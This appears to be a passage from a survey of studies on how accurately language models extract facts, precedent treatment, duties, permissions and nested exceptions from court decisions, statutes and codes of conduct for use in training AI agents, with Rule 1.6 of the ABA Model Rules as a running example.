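*Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions* (Knap, Kvapilíková and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies of a recent model. The researchers used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra to extract details from 200 descriptions of drink-driving in Slovak criminal judgments, such as the time of the offence, the type of road, the status of the driver's licence and why the police stopped the car. To produce the reference labels, two law students independently annotated each description, and a third person settled their disagreements without seeing the model's answers.

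Each description was a short passage stating the conduct for which the court had convicted the driver. An earlier step had cut these passages out of the judgments. This made the task easier than reading a whole opinion, because the extractor never had to distinguish findings from allegations.

With the first version of the instructions, the model gave the correct value 52% of the time. The researchers rewrote the instructions after seeing where annotators and the model had gone wrong, and accuracy rose to 70%. It rose from 40% to 92% for the substance the driver had taken, but fell from 22% to 16% for the reason for the police check. Under the revised instructions, the model found the passage with the date of the offence 98.5% of the time.

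To find out where these differences came from, the researchers measured how often various pairs of annotators agreed. They used Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for luck. If *p*ₒ is the share of cases in which two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance given how often each uses each label, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the Slovak data, the students agreed on the type of vehicle in 90% of cases and on the type of road in 71%. After allowing for chance, though, agreement was slightly better on roads, with a kappa of 0.63 compared with 0.60 for vehicles. By these figures, chance alone would have produced about 75% agreement on vehicles, presumably because nearly all of them were cars, and only about 23% on roads.

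The following kappas are all for the revised instructions.

| Field | Student and student | Model and itself, run twice | Model and GPT-5 | Model and reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substance used | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Type of road | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| State of licence | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Reason for check | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

For the substance used, the model's labels were about as close to the reference labels as to those from its own second run. For the reason the police stopped the driver, agreement between the two runs was fairly high (0.67), but agreement with the reference labels was very low (0.12). Treating matching answers from two runs as a sign of quality would therefore have left many errors in the data.

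Knap and colleagues attribute much of the trouble with this field to unclear instructions. If the police stop a car because it is swerving, the reason could be a traffic violation or suspected drunk driving, and the students disagreed about which to choose. Unclear instructions probably don't explain all of the trouble, because the students followed the same instructions and still agreed with each other far more often than the model agreed with the reference labels. The comparison slightly favours the students, since the reference labels came from their annotations.

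Instructions for extracting data from legal texts have to specify which inferences from silence are allowed. For example, if a judgment doesn't mention a revoked or missing licence, the extractor needs a rule on whether it may treat the licence as valid. A longer list of permitted values for the state of the licence would not provide that rule.

A second set of 200 Slovak descriptions, about people who drove while banned, produced much better results. The researchers asked direct questions with closed lists of answers or fixed formats, and for most fields kappa against the reference labels was above 0.9. The clearest exception was whether the driver had committed any further traffic violation. On that question, agreement was 0.60 between the model's two runs, 0.08 between the model and the reference labels, and 0.10 between the students. The students disagreed mostly because one had overlooked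 a violation that the other had noted.

These results are for a model at its minimal reasoning setting, where it reasons very little before answering. More reasoning might well improve the fields that depend on inference, but the study did not test this, so its scores don't measure the best a late-2026 model can do. They may still be realistic for a project with a million opinions to process, because extra reasoning costs money.

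### How a later court treated an earlier case

A judge who cites a precedent may follow it, criticise it, explain why it does not apply, or declare that it is no longer law. Lawyers need to know which of these the judge did. The distinction would also matter for an agent that learned norms from cases, since it could learn the opposite of the current rule from an overruled decision.

Overruling should be the easiest of these to detect, because the court normally announces it. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, collected 236 examples in which the US Supreme Court expressly overruled one or more of its own precedents. They gave each model the full text of the later decision, including any dissents, and asked which cases it had overruled. Half of the decisions were longer than 17,600 words. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a complete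 and correct answer for 73% of the examples and OpenAI's GPT-5 for 71%. Typical mistakes were naming only one of several overruled cases or naming a case that the opinion merely mentioned. Some answers named a case that did not appear in the text.

The researchers also named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier. The correct answer was always yes. GPT-5 answered yes 75% of the time and wrongly answered no in 55 cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered yes only 42% of the time and otherwise usually answered "unknown", although it had been much better at finding the overruled case unprompted. Both models scored 100% when the researchers asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, but the dates alone are enough to answer that.

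GPT-5 scored 82% on decisions since 1954 and 35% on those before 1882, though the 35% figure is rough because it comes from only 17 decisions. An extractor that works well on recent opinions may still be unreliable on older ones in the same collection.

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, tested finer distinctions. Their reference labels came from Paul Hellyer, a law librarian who had checked how well commercial legal databases report the later treatment of cases. Demir and Canbaz left out the examples that Hellyer considered ambiguous and kept 239 for which they could get the text of the later case. If Hellyer had accepted more than one label for an example, any of them counted as correct. They tested four models with 16 detailed labels, and again with five broad labels that group the detailed ones.

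Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on the broad labels, at 79.1%, and GPT-5-mini on the detailed ones, at 67.7%. Both are smaller, cheaper versions of their makers' leading models at the time. The scores look less impressive given that a program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would have scored 65%. That label, which covers cases that the later court declined to apply or extend, was an acceptable answer for 156 of the 239 examples.

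Recall shows where the best model on the broad labels went wrong:

| How the later court treated the precedent | Examples | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Limited or distinguished | 156 | 80% |
| Conflict noted | 16 | 75% |
| Invalidated | 30 | 70% |
| Criticized or questioned | 49 | 55% |
| Neutral citation | 10 | 50% |

GPT-5-mini missed nearly half the cases in which the later court criticised or questioned the precedent. With the detailed labels, it recognised only 4 of the 36 "criticized by" examples and none of the 9 "questioned by" examples. Some errors are debatable. In one case, a court complained that an earlier rule had led to "unintended and inequitable results" and refused to follow it. The model answered "criticized", but the reference label was "not followed". Demir and Canbaz accept that both answers are defensible.

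Plain accuracy counts a close call like this the same as mistaking an overruled case for a valid one, so Demir and Canbaz also scored the size of each error. They ranked the broad labels by severity: 1 for a neutral citation, 2 for a noted conflict, 3 for limited or distinguished, 4 for criticized or questioned and 5 for invalidated. The size of an error is the distance between the model's label and the correct one, so calling an invalidated case neutral is an error of 4 points and calling a criticized case distinguished is an error of 1. The Average Severity Error is the average over all the examples.

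Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest average error, 0.39 steps. If all of that error comes from the 21% of answers that were wrong, those answers were on average almost two steps from the right one, so many of the mistakes were more serious than choosing a neighbouring label. The scale is debatable, since it assumes that every step is equally important.

It is also unclear how hard the test was. The paper states in one place that the models received only the paragraphs that discuss the precedent, and in another that they received the full text of the later case. If they received only the paragraphs, the test was easier, because someone had already found the relevant passage.

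### Holdings, reasons and whose view it is

There is much less evidence on whether models can extract what a court held and why. A common test takes a passage that cites a case, removes the short description of the holding and has the model pick the missing description from a list. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) uses this test with five candidates and, in one version, an extra option for "none of these". The extra option is useful because a model without it has to choose a candidate even when all five are wrong. But recognising a holding among five is easier than writing one from a full opinion, which is what an extractor does when it turns cases into rules.

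Models can also get the result right and the reasoning wrong. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a set of tests based on the work of Korean courts, describes a case in which the Supreme Court held a mortgage contract void because one party had lacked the mental capacity to make it. The court rejected the appeal court's reasoning and sent the case back. One model, A.X 3.1 Light, accepted a summary that said the Supreme Court had agreed with the appeal court and that capacity depended on something like a fixed IQ score. Another, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted a summary that had the right conclusion but left out the evidence about the party's capacity and the Supreme Court's rebuttal of the lower court. An agent trained on the first summary would learn a rule that the court never laid down. Both models are small, and an error rate can't be estimated from one case.

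Demir and Canbaz found a related mistake in the model's reading of an American case. The court corrected a claimant who had read a precedent, *Kail v. Heckler*, too broadly. The model mistook this correction for a narrowing of the precedent itself, although it had been instructed to consider only how the court treated the precedent.

A similar error occurred in the M&T records, where the plaintiffs' allegations appeared as the court's findings. None of these studies reports how often a model mistakes a party's argument for the court's view, which may be the most important error rate for anyone who wants to turn court opinions into rewards. Zhang and colleagues included dissents in their texts but did not count how many errors came from them.

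Reliable reference labels for questions about legal reasoning are expensive and hard to produce. *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* (2025) notes that labeling a judge's mode of reasoning or the precedents that control a case takes considerable expertise, and that experts do not always agree. For *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), three annotators answered fourteen questions about the legal philosophy behind majority and dissenting opinions of the US Supreme Court. Their agreement was 0.474 on a version of kappa for more than two annotators. The researchers kept all three sets of answers instead of settling on one.

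Simpler labels contain errors too. *LAMUS* (2026), which labels the role of each sentence in a collection of American court opinions, used a GPT model to check 4,042 sentences from Texas criminal cases that people had already labelled. The model disagreed with the human label on 1,058 of them, about a quarter, and human annotators then reviewed those sentences. Not every disagreement is a human error, but when a model scores 80% against labels like these, some of the missing 20% may be the annotators' mistakes.

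### The fields that training needs

Models are generally less accurate when extracting a field requires more legal judgment. Comparisons within a single study are better evidence of this than comparisons between studies, because models, courts, languages and marking rules differ from study to study. Using the same model and texts, Knap and colleagues found 98.5% accuracy for locating the date and 16% for the reason for a police check. Lawma came much closer to human coders on the subject of a case than on its political direction.

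The tribunal study is the main exception, where the model scored 99.6% on extracting the reasons behind a decision. The score is probably so high largely because the judgments were short and had no dissents, and because the expert was marking the model's own wording. The result still suggests that models can extract reasons well when a judge states them briefly and in a predictable place, but many of the opinions developers would want for training are longer and less orderly.

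Better models will raise these scores, and most of the models in these studies already have stronger successors. The harder fields will probably still score lower, partly because people also disagree about them. When two trained annotators disagree, no extractor can match both, so a developer has to choose which reading to teach.

The fields most useful for teaching an agent good conduct are the court's view of what somebody did, its reasons, and the rule that follows. The date of the judgment and the name of the court are of little use. Evidence of accuracy is weakest for the most useful fields, and an overall score can hide errors in them. Suppose a record has nine clerical fields that are each 99% accurate and a tenth, the court's verdict on the conduct, that is 70% accurate. The average accuracy is about 96%, but if rewards are based on the verdict, three in ten are wrong.

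## How duties, permissions and exceptions change in conversion

A code of conduct has no dissents or procedural stages, so it avoids some of the problems that court opinions cause. But an extractor can find the right sentence in a code and still change what it requires. In the accountant's rule, "may" became "must". Dropping an "unless" or replacing an "and" with an "or" can distort a rule just as badly.

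### The parts of a rule

US states adapt the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct for their own binding codes. Under Rule 1.6(a), a lawyer "shall not reveal" information relating to the representation of a client unless the client gives informed consent, permission is implicit in the work, or paragraph (b) allows it. Paragraph (b) lists seven purposes for which a lawyer "may reveal" information, as far as she reasonably believes necessary. They include preventing reasonably certain death or serious injury, proving a claim in a dispute with the client, and obeying a court order.

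| Part | Content in Rule 1.6 |
|---|---|
| Who has the duty | A lawyer |
| Normative force | Forbidden |
| Act | Revealing information |
| Condition | The information relates to the representation of a client |
| Exceptions | Informed consent; implied permission; reasonable belief that disclosure is necessary for one of seven purposes |
| Exception to an exception | A lawyer who changes firms may reveal information to check for conflicts of interest, but not if this would compromise the attorney-client privilege or otherwise prejudice the client |

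Using ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the ban applies when

¬(consent ∨ implied permission ∨ (necessary ∧ (purpose₁ ∨ purpose₂ ∨ … ∨ purpose₇)))

An exception to a ban may also either permit an act or require it. The exceptions in Rule 1.6(b) allow a lawyer to disclose confidences but, as the official comment confirms, do not require it. Other rules may require disclosure. Rule 3.3, for instance, can oblige a lawyer to correct false evidence in court even if this exposes a confidence.

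Some extraction schemas record exceptions separately. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026), which converts traffic rules into the logic programming language Prolog, has the model record obligation, prohibition or permission in one field and any stated exceptions in another. An extractor with fields only for person, action and force would have to put the exceptions of Rule 1.6 in the action field or leave them out.

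### What three small changes would do

The cases in this part are illustrations based on the wording of Rule 1.6, not on an experiment. Suppose a developer trains an agent to advise lawyers and penalises any advice that breaches the extracted rule. A client tells his lawyer that his factory has leaked toxic waste into a town's water supply, and that people who drink the water are reasonably certain to become seriously ill.

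If "may" became "must", the agent would treat the lawyer's silence as a breach. Many people would welcome that, and the Illinois version of the rule does say "shall" for threats to life. But in the Model Rule, the same "may" applies to all seven purposes for which a lawyer can disclose information. For example, when a client refuses to pay a bill, the lawyer may reveal what she needs to prove her claim. Under the altered record, she would have to reveal it, even if she would rather lose the fee than embarrass the client.

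Losing an exception makes a ban too broad. Without the exceptions, the agent would advise the lawyer to say nothing about the water. It would also block ordinary work, such as a client's request that his lawyer send some accounts to a buyer, because the record would no longer mention consent. Losing a limit on an exception makes the ban too narrow. If only the limit on conflict checks were lost, the agent would let a lawyer pass privileged information to her new firm.

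Replacing "and" with "or" can also loosen the rule. One of the seven purposes is to prevent a client's crime or fraud that is reasonably certain to cause substantial financial injury and for which the client has used the lawyer's services. If either condition were enough, the agent could let a lawyer disclose a fraud that had nothing to do with her work, or one that would cost the victim almost nothing. Replacing "or" with "and" between the seven purposes would allow disclosure only when all seven applied at once, which would practically never happen.

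A developer who tested only ordinary cases would not detect any of these changes. A lawyer who gossips about a client at dinner, for example, breaks the rule in every version.

### Words that signal a duty

The "must" in "I must see that film" doesn't impose a duty. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) tested how strongly models react to such words. They took everyday sentences from an ethics dataset, such as "I put extra protein powder in my daughter's shake after her run", and used GPT-4 to produce versions with "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to". Then they had other models classify each sentence as "deontic" or not, a linguists' term for language about duty and permission. GPT-4o classified 2% of the plain sentences and 98% of the altered ones as deontic. Five other models, including GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Llama 3.1, did so for at most 4% of the plain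 sentences and between 54% and 96% of the altered ones.

People react to these words too, but less strongly. A hundred participants rated how far sentences with and without "must" implied an obligation. For everyday sentences, their average rating on a scale from 0 to 5 was 1.90 without "must" and 3.33 with it, while GPT-4o's was 0.10 without it and 4.90 with it. The paper's appendix describes the participants' scale as running from 1 to 5, so the scores may not be exactly comparable, but this could hardly explain why the participants' average rose by 1.43 and GPT-4o's by 4.80. The participants also disagreed a good deal about the sentences with "must", whereas GPT-4o's ratings barely varied.

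GPT-4o was arguably right, since "I must play with the boy's cars" is grammatically a sentence of obligation, whether or not anybody has a real duty to play with them. Park and colleagues also tried two other wordings of the question. When they asked whether the sentence was "an obligation", the effect remained. When they asked whether it "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the Korean model Exaone almost always said no to everyday sentences, with or without the added word. The other models still said yes more often when the word was there.

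The objection therefore has some force for GPT-4o, whose answers depended heavily on how the question defined a duty, but it doesn't explain the other models' answers. The strict question is also a poor test of understanding, because very few duties hold in all cases. Rule 1.6 has exceptions, so a careful lawyer would have to answer no even though the rule plainly binds her. GPT-4o may have taken "all cases" literally.

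The differences between the added words matter more for extraction. Averaged over the models, everyday sentences counted as deontic 86% of the time with "must", 79% with "should" and 64% with "have to". Counting "should" as deontic isn't necessarily a mistake, since a linguist would too. But professional codes often use "should" for recommendations, and an extractor with a yes-or-no field for duties would probably record most of them as binding.

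Models also missed duties that had no keyword. Another set of sentences described someone's role and what they did, for example a laboratory technician who keeps samples sealed until testing. GPT-4o called only 6% of these sentences deontic until Park and colleagues added a word such as "must". People gave similar sentences an average rating of 3.11 without such a word. Some real codes also phrase duties as descriptions. For example, the American Psychological Association's ethics code prohibits fabrication with the sentence "Psychologists do not fabricate data". An extractor working from such a code would at least have the source as a clue, which the test sentences lacked.

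The bias is fairly easy to reduce. A prompt with two positive and two negative examples and an instruction to explain the reasoning cut the share of everyday sentences with keywords that six models labelled deontic from 88% to 28%. The models still labelled 95% of the role-based duties correctly. In 110 scenarios where a duty clashed with an emergency, such as a volunteer shift and a sudden family crisis, the added words had no consistent effect on whether models classified the duty as still applying. The bias seems to affect the labelling of isolated sentences more than reasoning about a situation, so it remains a problem for extraction, which often consists of labelling sentences in isolation.

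All of these models date from 2024. Park and colleagues left out "may" because its meaning varies, so their study doesn't measure the change from "may" to "must" that would distort Rule 1.6.

An extractor may also rewrite rules in its own words, so its habits as a writer could matter. Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026), in *The Deontic Gap*, counted words of obligation in texts by people and by models. These are the averages for a collection of narrative texts and a collection of questions and answers, per 10,000 words:

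| Expression | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| have to | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| should | 6.1 | 4.6 |
| need to | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| must | 2.5 | 3.4 |

In fiction, the models underused "must" as well. Hart and colleagues suggest that models have learned the habits of formal prose, where "must" fits better than "have to". They studied free writing, in which the model chooses what to say as well as how to say it. They did not ask models to rewrite rules, and they did not count "may" or test professional legal writing. Their results are a reason to check whether models change "should" to "must" when extracting rules from a code, but they do not show whether this happens.

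### Rules written as logic

There is more direct evidence from attempts to turn legal texts into formal logic, from which a program can work out what somebody has to do. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, used a logic with symbols for obligation [O], prohibition [F] and permission [P]. "Defeasible" means that a rule's conclusion stands only until a stronger rule defeats it. Each rule consists of conditions and a conclusion, and a ranking settles conflicts between rules. A small part of Rule 1.6 would look like this:

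- r₁: client information ⇒ [F] reveal
- r₂: client information, informed consent ⇒ [P] reveal
- r₂ outranks r₁

Without the ranking, the program would have one rule against disclosure and one for it whenever a client consented, and no way to choose.

Horner and colleagues gave models 22 passages on complaint handling from an Australian telecommunications code and compared the output with 52 rules that experts had written. The models labelled the normative force correctly every time. In an early trial, one output had turned a supplier's permission to close a complaint, once the customer agreed, into an obligation to close it, but the error did not recur after the researchers improved the instructions. The results suggest that the keyword bias does less harm when a model is given a real code and detailed instructions, though 22 passages from one code are a small sample.

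One of the examples in those instructions also shows how an exception can wrongly become a duty. The source clause requires certain suppliers to keep personal information confidential, except as required to manage a complaint with the industry ombudsman or with the consumer's express consent. The sample answer permits disclosure if the consumer consents but requires it if the ombudsman requests it. That reading is defensible, because "as required" may refer to a duty in some other rule, but the clause itself only allows disclosure. Rule 1.6 has a similar structure, so an extractor that followed the example could make some of the lawyer's optional disclosures compulsory.

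The models had more trouble with conditions than with force. OpenAI's o3 gave the right conclusion for 44 of the 52 expert rules, but both the conclusion and the conditions matched for only 36 (69%). No other set-up did better. Typical faults were missing or superfluous conditions and an "and" where the text had "or". One output about closing complaints listed four situations in which the supplier may close them but omitted the general ban on doing so. A similar error in Rule 1.6 would keep the disclosures permitted by paragraph (b) but drop paragraph (a), leaving an agent with no rule against other disclosures.

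The 69% reflects more than mistakes. The scoring allowed each expert rule only one match, so a model lost points if it correctly split a rule in two. It also lost points for valid rules that the experts left out, such as the supplier's duty to explain its priorities to a customer who asks for urgent treatment. Experts often disagree, too. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders encoded the same parts of the Australian Copyright Act. Working independently, they agreed on the meaning of about 3% of the rules. After they settled on a shared vocabulary, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%.

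The test was too easy in another respect. Horner and colleagues left out the ranking between rules because the passages seldom needed it, so they did not test whether models can state which rule takes precedence, and exceptions depend on that ranking.

### Exceptions inside exceptions

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Statute to Control Flow*, tested exactly this. They call it "silent scope omission" when a model applies a general rule and drops an exception without any sign that something is missing. Their benchmark has 2,290 items from Chinese laws and policies, US tax law, the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) and company policies. A model must convert each one into a "span-grounded deontic tree", in which every part of the rule points to the exact words it came from. If a rule has conditions *C* and an exception *T*, the tree contains two branches:

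- general rule: *C* ∧ ¬*T*
- exception: *C* ∧ *T*

The two branches can never both apply, and software can detect a tree that mentions the exception in only one of them. If a model omits the exception entirely, the tree may still be consistent.

Chen and colleagues scored the trees with F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 for a perfect answer. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 0.42 and 0.45 for finding the parts of a rule, but only 0.22 to 0.25 for connecting them correctly. In passages that contained exceptions, they found 55% to 64% of them. The score for connections fell further when exceptions had exceptions of their own:

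| Model | No exception | One exception | Nested exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

Chen and colleagues also compared passages of similar length and concluded that longer passages do not explain the drop. The models often detected that a rule had several layers but attached them to the wrong words. In Rule 1.6, a model might apply the proviso about prejudice to the client to all seven purposes, when it limits only the conflict check. Under that reading, the lawyer could not warn anyone about the water, because a warning would prejudice the client.

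The low scores partly reflect a demanding format. Even without exceptions, no model scored above 0.24 for connections, and the three leading models returned no tree for 16% to 23% of the material. A tree can also closely resemble the reference tree and still lack nearly all the exceptions, because exceptions are the smaller part of a rule. Chen and colleagues point out that the models' trees were often close to correct, with a similarity to the reference trees of around 0.6, but a much simpler parsing program scored 0.67 on similarity while finding only 2% of the exceptions in passages that had them.

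A strong language model drafted the benchmark's trees, and legally trained annotators corrected them. In a sample of 200 drafts, 80 (40%) had the right structure without edits. For passages with nested exceptions, the share was only 25%. People found the task hard too. Two annotators working independently on complex passages agreed completely on how the exceptions connected about 66% of the time.

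The language of the source can also change the result. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well on Chinese provisions and their official English translations, but its two trees for the same provision often had different structures. In some translations, a proviso that clearly belonged to one exception in the Chinese looked like an independent condition.

Models do much better when they only have to apply a rule to a case, as a judge model does in training. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, gave models the text of a rule and the facts about a person or an insurance claim. They wrote 225 scenarios and tested eight models, though not every model on every scenario. An invented law on spacecraft crews had the longest trail of errors. It requires 500 flight hours and a licence, but exempts people aged 60 or over, unless the mission is orbital. Anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt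 in any case. A person therefore meets the requirement if

(500 hours ∧ licence) ∨ (aged 60 or over ∧ ¬orbital) ∨ 1,000 hours

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 spacecraft scenarios right. In the other seven, it rejected someone who qualified. The researchers ran each of those scenarios ten times, and it was wrong all 70 times. For example, it turned down a 59-year-old with exactly 1,000 hours, apparently because it treated the exemption for veterans as if it depended on age. To stop the model from missing exemptions, the researchers told it to consider each one independently. Wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but the model now applied exemptions too freely and wrongly approved 20 people.

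By April, the same model got 67 of the 68 right with the original instructions, and GPT-5.4 had already got all 68 right in March. On 20 new insurance scenarios designed to be especially hard, Claude Opus 4.7 got 18 right. GPT-5.4 got 19 at its default setting and 20 when told to reason a little. So the strongest models of spring 2026 made few mistakes in applying exceptions, and later models may make even fewer.

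Simpson and his co-authors work for Aethis, a company that builds a competing product. Its engine has a language model convert rules into formal constraints, which a conventional program then applies. The engine scored 100% on the 225 scenarios, but the answer key came from the same formal rules the engine was running. The score therefore shows that the program executes its rules correctly but, as the paper acknowledges, doesn't guarantee that the rules match the law.

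Models can apply nested exceptions almost perfectly, yet struggle to write them down. These findings come from different models and texts, but the tasks also differ. A model that decides a case has the full text and needs only the exceptions relevant to the facts. A model that extracts rules has to capture every exception in advance, including those that rarely matter, and an agent trained on its output can't go back to the source for what is missing.

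### Where conversion becomes interpretation

Other errors involve no lost "unless" or swapped "or". *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) describes an attempt to convert Article 6 of the GDPR, which sets out when an organisation may lawfully process personal data. PROLEG is a version of Prolog for legal reasoning that keeps general rules apart from exceptions and represents who has to prove what. A customised ChatGPT-5 wrote if-then rules and a draft program, and legal experts reviewed them. They published examples of errors without scores, so the study can't show how common the errors are:

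- Whether consent is free depends, "inter alia" (among other things), on whether a company demands it in return for a service that doesn't need the data. ChatGPT turned this one factor into a decisive test.
- An organisation may process data to prepare a contract if the person concerned has asked it to. One generated rule left out the request.
- A rule about legal obligations contained the phrase "without an EU legal mandate", which has no basis in the source.
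- ChatGPT narrowed a person's "vital interests" to those essential for life or physical integrity.

The last item is debatable. The reviewers objected that property can also be a vital interest, but recital 46, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, refers to an interest "essential for the life" of a person. ChatGPT was instructed to consult the recitals, so it may have followed the regulation more closely than the reviewers did.

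The consent error would be easy to repeat with Rule 1.6, which relies on terms such as "substantial" and "reasonably believes". An extractor that replaced "substantial injury to the financial interests" with a loss above $10,000 would make the rule easier to score but remove the judgment that the drafters left to the lawyer.

A converted rule can produce the correct outcome and still misplace the burden of proof. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026) gives an example from the article on sensitive data, such as health records, which bans processing unless an exception applies. The model turned the exceptions into eight conditions that someone had to establish before the ban applied, such as the absence of a medical or research purpose. The outcome was correct when all the facts were known. But the original ban applies until someone shows that an exception applies,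 while the converted ban applies only after someone has ruled out all eight exceptions.

This matters for training because case descriptions rarely list the exceptions that did not apply. If Rule 1.6 took this form, a judge model could penalise a lawyer for gossiping about a client only if the description stated that the client had not consented, that no life was at risk, that no court had ordered disclosure, and so on for every other exception.

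Some legal provisions have no agreed reading for a conversion to preserve. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026), nine models converted ten provisions of EU law into trees of conditions, and a program searched for every combination of facts on which two versions gave different answers. Even versions with very similar structures gave different answers in many cases. On the AI Act's ban on certain kinds of biometric categorisation, the models split evenly over whether police could use a system that sorts people by race. Legal commentators also disagree about this, so neither answer was plainly a misreading. A developer who used only one of the nine models would not learn from its output that the provision could be read another way.

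The same kind of search can expose plain mistakes. If one version of the fraud exception in Rule 1.6 used "and" and the other used "or", the search would find the case of a client whose fraud never involved the lawyer. A reviewer might miss the changed word when reading the rule translated back into prose, but would probably notice the mistake on seeing that one version let the lawyer report this client.

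## How codes of conduct and policies become rules and examples

Rules are only part of a code of conduct, so an extractor can get every "may" and "unless" right and still misrepresent the document. A typical code also has a preamble, definitions, statements of principle, procedures and annexes. Before the code can be used for training, people or, in some projects, a model must decide which passages to take, which ones belong together, and what to do with a sentence like "act with integrity", which nobody can mark as passed or failed.

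### A pipeline from policy to rules

Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Governance for AI*, describe a pipeline that converts policy prose into machine-readable rules. They intended the rules for testing and controlling AI systems, but a judge model could also apply them during training. The pipeline has six steps:

1. Software splits the document into passages and keeps the heading and citation of each. Single sentences gave incomplete rules when a qualification stood in the next sentence, and overlapping windows gave duplicates, so the researchers settled on paragraphs.
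2. An optional filter keeps sentences that probably contain a rule. It looks for words of duty and exception, deadlines and named actors, and gives less weight to definitions.
3. A language model writes each rule as a record with fixed fields, such as whom it applies to and what it requires. Another model looks for gaps and contradictions in the record, and a third makes small repairs.
4. Software merges duplicates, including records that differ in wording but seem to mean the same.
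5. A model decides whether each rule is testable, meaning that it allows a clear pass or fail, and what evidence would settle it.
6. If the evidence is simply what an AI system receives and writes, a model generates example prompts. Some are harmless and others try to provoke a violation.

The researchers ran the pipeline on part of the EU AI Act, the HIPAA privacy rule, Microsoft's internal responsible AI standard, and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency. Processing all four documents cost about $20. To get reference labels, two people annotated each sampled passage independently and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements.

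| Document | Human-marked passages for which the pipeline produced a rule | F1 for finding passages | Similarity of the records' contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 55% | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| NIST framework | 71% | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| HIPAA privacy rule | 76% | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| Microsoft standard | 75% | 0.84 | 0.30 |

The last column gives the average score across the fields of a record, on a scale from 0 to 1. For most fields, a language model rated how similar the extracted text was to the human version. Datla and colleagues conclude that their rules "closely match strong human baselines". That conclusion is fair for finding the right passages, but a similarity of 0.24 to 0.30 is hard to call a close match. Differences in wording may account for some of the gap, and two people writing rules independently would not score 1 either.

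In a separate comparison of extraction models, GPT-5-mini did better. With the checking and repair steps, it reached an F1 of 0.98 for passages and a similarity of 0.39 for contents. Similarity was 0.56 for what the rule requires, 0.43 for its conditions and 0.93 for its exceptions. The score for exceptions is surprisingly high, since much larger models struggle to write exceptions down. This is probably because most rules had no exception and two empty fields counted as a match. It is also unclear where the exceptions were stored, because the main text describes fields for conditions and exceptions, but the schema printed in the appendix has neither and rejects extra fields.

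Automatic repair did not reliably help. Datla and colleagues report that it improved coverage for both models they compared, but their figures show an improvement only for GPT-5-mini. For GPT-4o-mini, coverage fell from 89% to 80%, and the similarity of requirements fell from 0.40 to 0.27.

The researchers also used three HIPAA rules to filter an assistant's replies to 60 prompts, and violations fell from 34% to 5%. A language model judged the replies against the extracted description of each rule, so an assistant that obeyed a badly extracted rule would have passed. Extracted rules can evidently change what a system does, but this test did not establish whether the system then complies with HIPAA.

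Datla and colleagues list failures that include dropped qualifiers, nested exceptions, conditions outside the extracted passage, and blurred distinctions between "may", "should" and "shall". They recommend human oversight where the stakes are high.

Another loss, which they do not list, affects whole documents. NIST's framework is voluntary, but NIST states this for the document as a whole, not in every sentence. The schema has a field called "requirement" but no field for whether the source is binding, so the 117 rules from the voluntary framework have the same form as the 77 from HIPAA, which is law. Each record names its source document, so a developer could restore the distinction, but only if they knew to look for it.

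### Which passages get in

The lending policy of Austria's Erste Bank has 90 numbered paragraphs. Voboril (2026), in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, had Claude Opus 4.8 go through them one at a time. The model first decided whether a paragraph contained a concrete requirement for the content of a loan application. If it did, the model checked whether at least one sample application contained the matching information. It discarded any paragraph that failed either test, and each run ended with 34 to 36 rules.

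The discarded material included definitions, procedures, and governance duties such as the "four-eyes" principle, under which a second person must approve a decision. Leaving these out is sensible for checking loan paperwork. But if a developer reused the remaining rules to teach an agent the bank's lending policy, the agent would learn what an application must contain but not who may approve it.

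The second filter could remove requirements that staff routinely neglect. The sample applications may contain no trace of such a requirement, and the extractor would then drop it as irrelevant. As a result, the rule set would reflect the bank's practice more than its policy.

Voboril ran the extraction five times. Of 37 distinct rules, 33 appeared in every run, including all 16 that an expert had marked as critical. This is good evidence that important rules don't go missing at random. Nobody scored the wording of the rules against the policy, so the result doesn't measure fidelity. When the system applied the rules to 11 real applications, it flagged 11 of the 13 known departures from policy. It also raised false alarms, and Voboril did not separate those caused by a badly extracted rule from those caused by a misread application.

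### Choosing articles from the French Penal Code

People can also make the selection themselves. In *Statutory AI*, Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026) picked articles of the French Penal Code for five themes: fraud, violence, discrimination, abuse of vulnerable people, and disclosure of confidential information. They translated the articles into English. A model sorted each user's prompt into a theme, and the model under test answered it. That model then received the articles for the theme, criticised its own answer against them and revised it. The researchers did not train any model on the articles.

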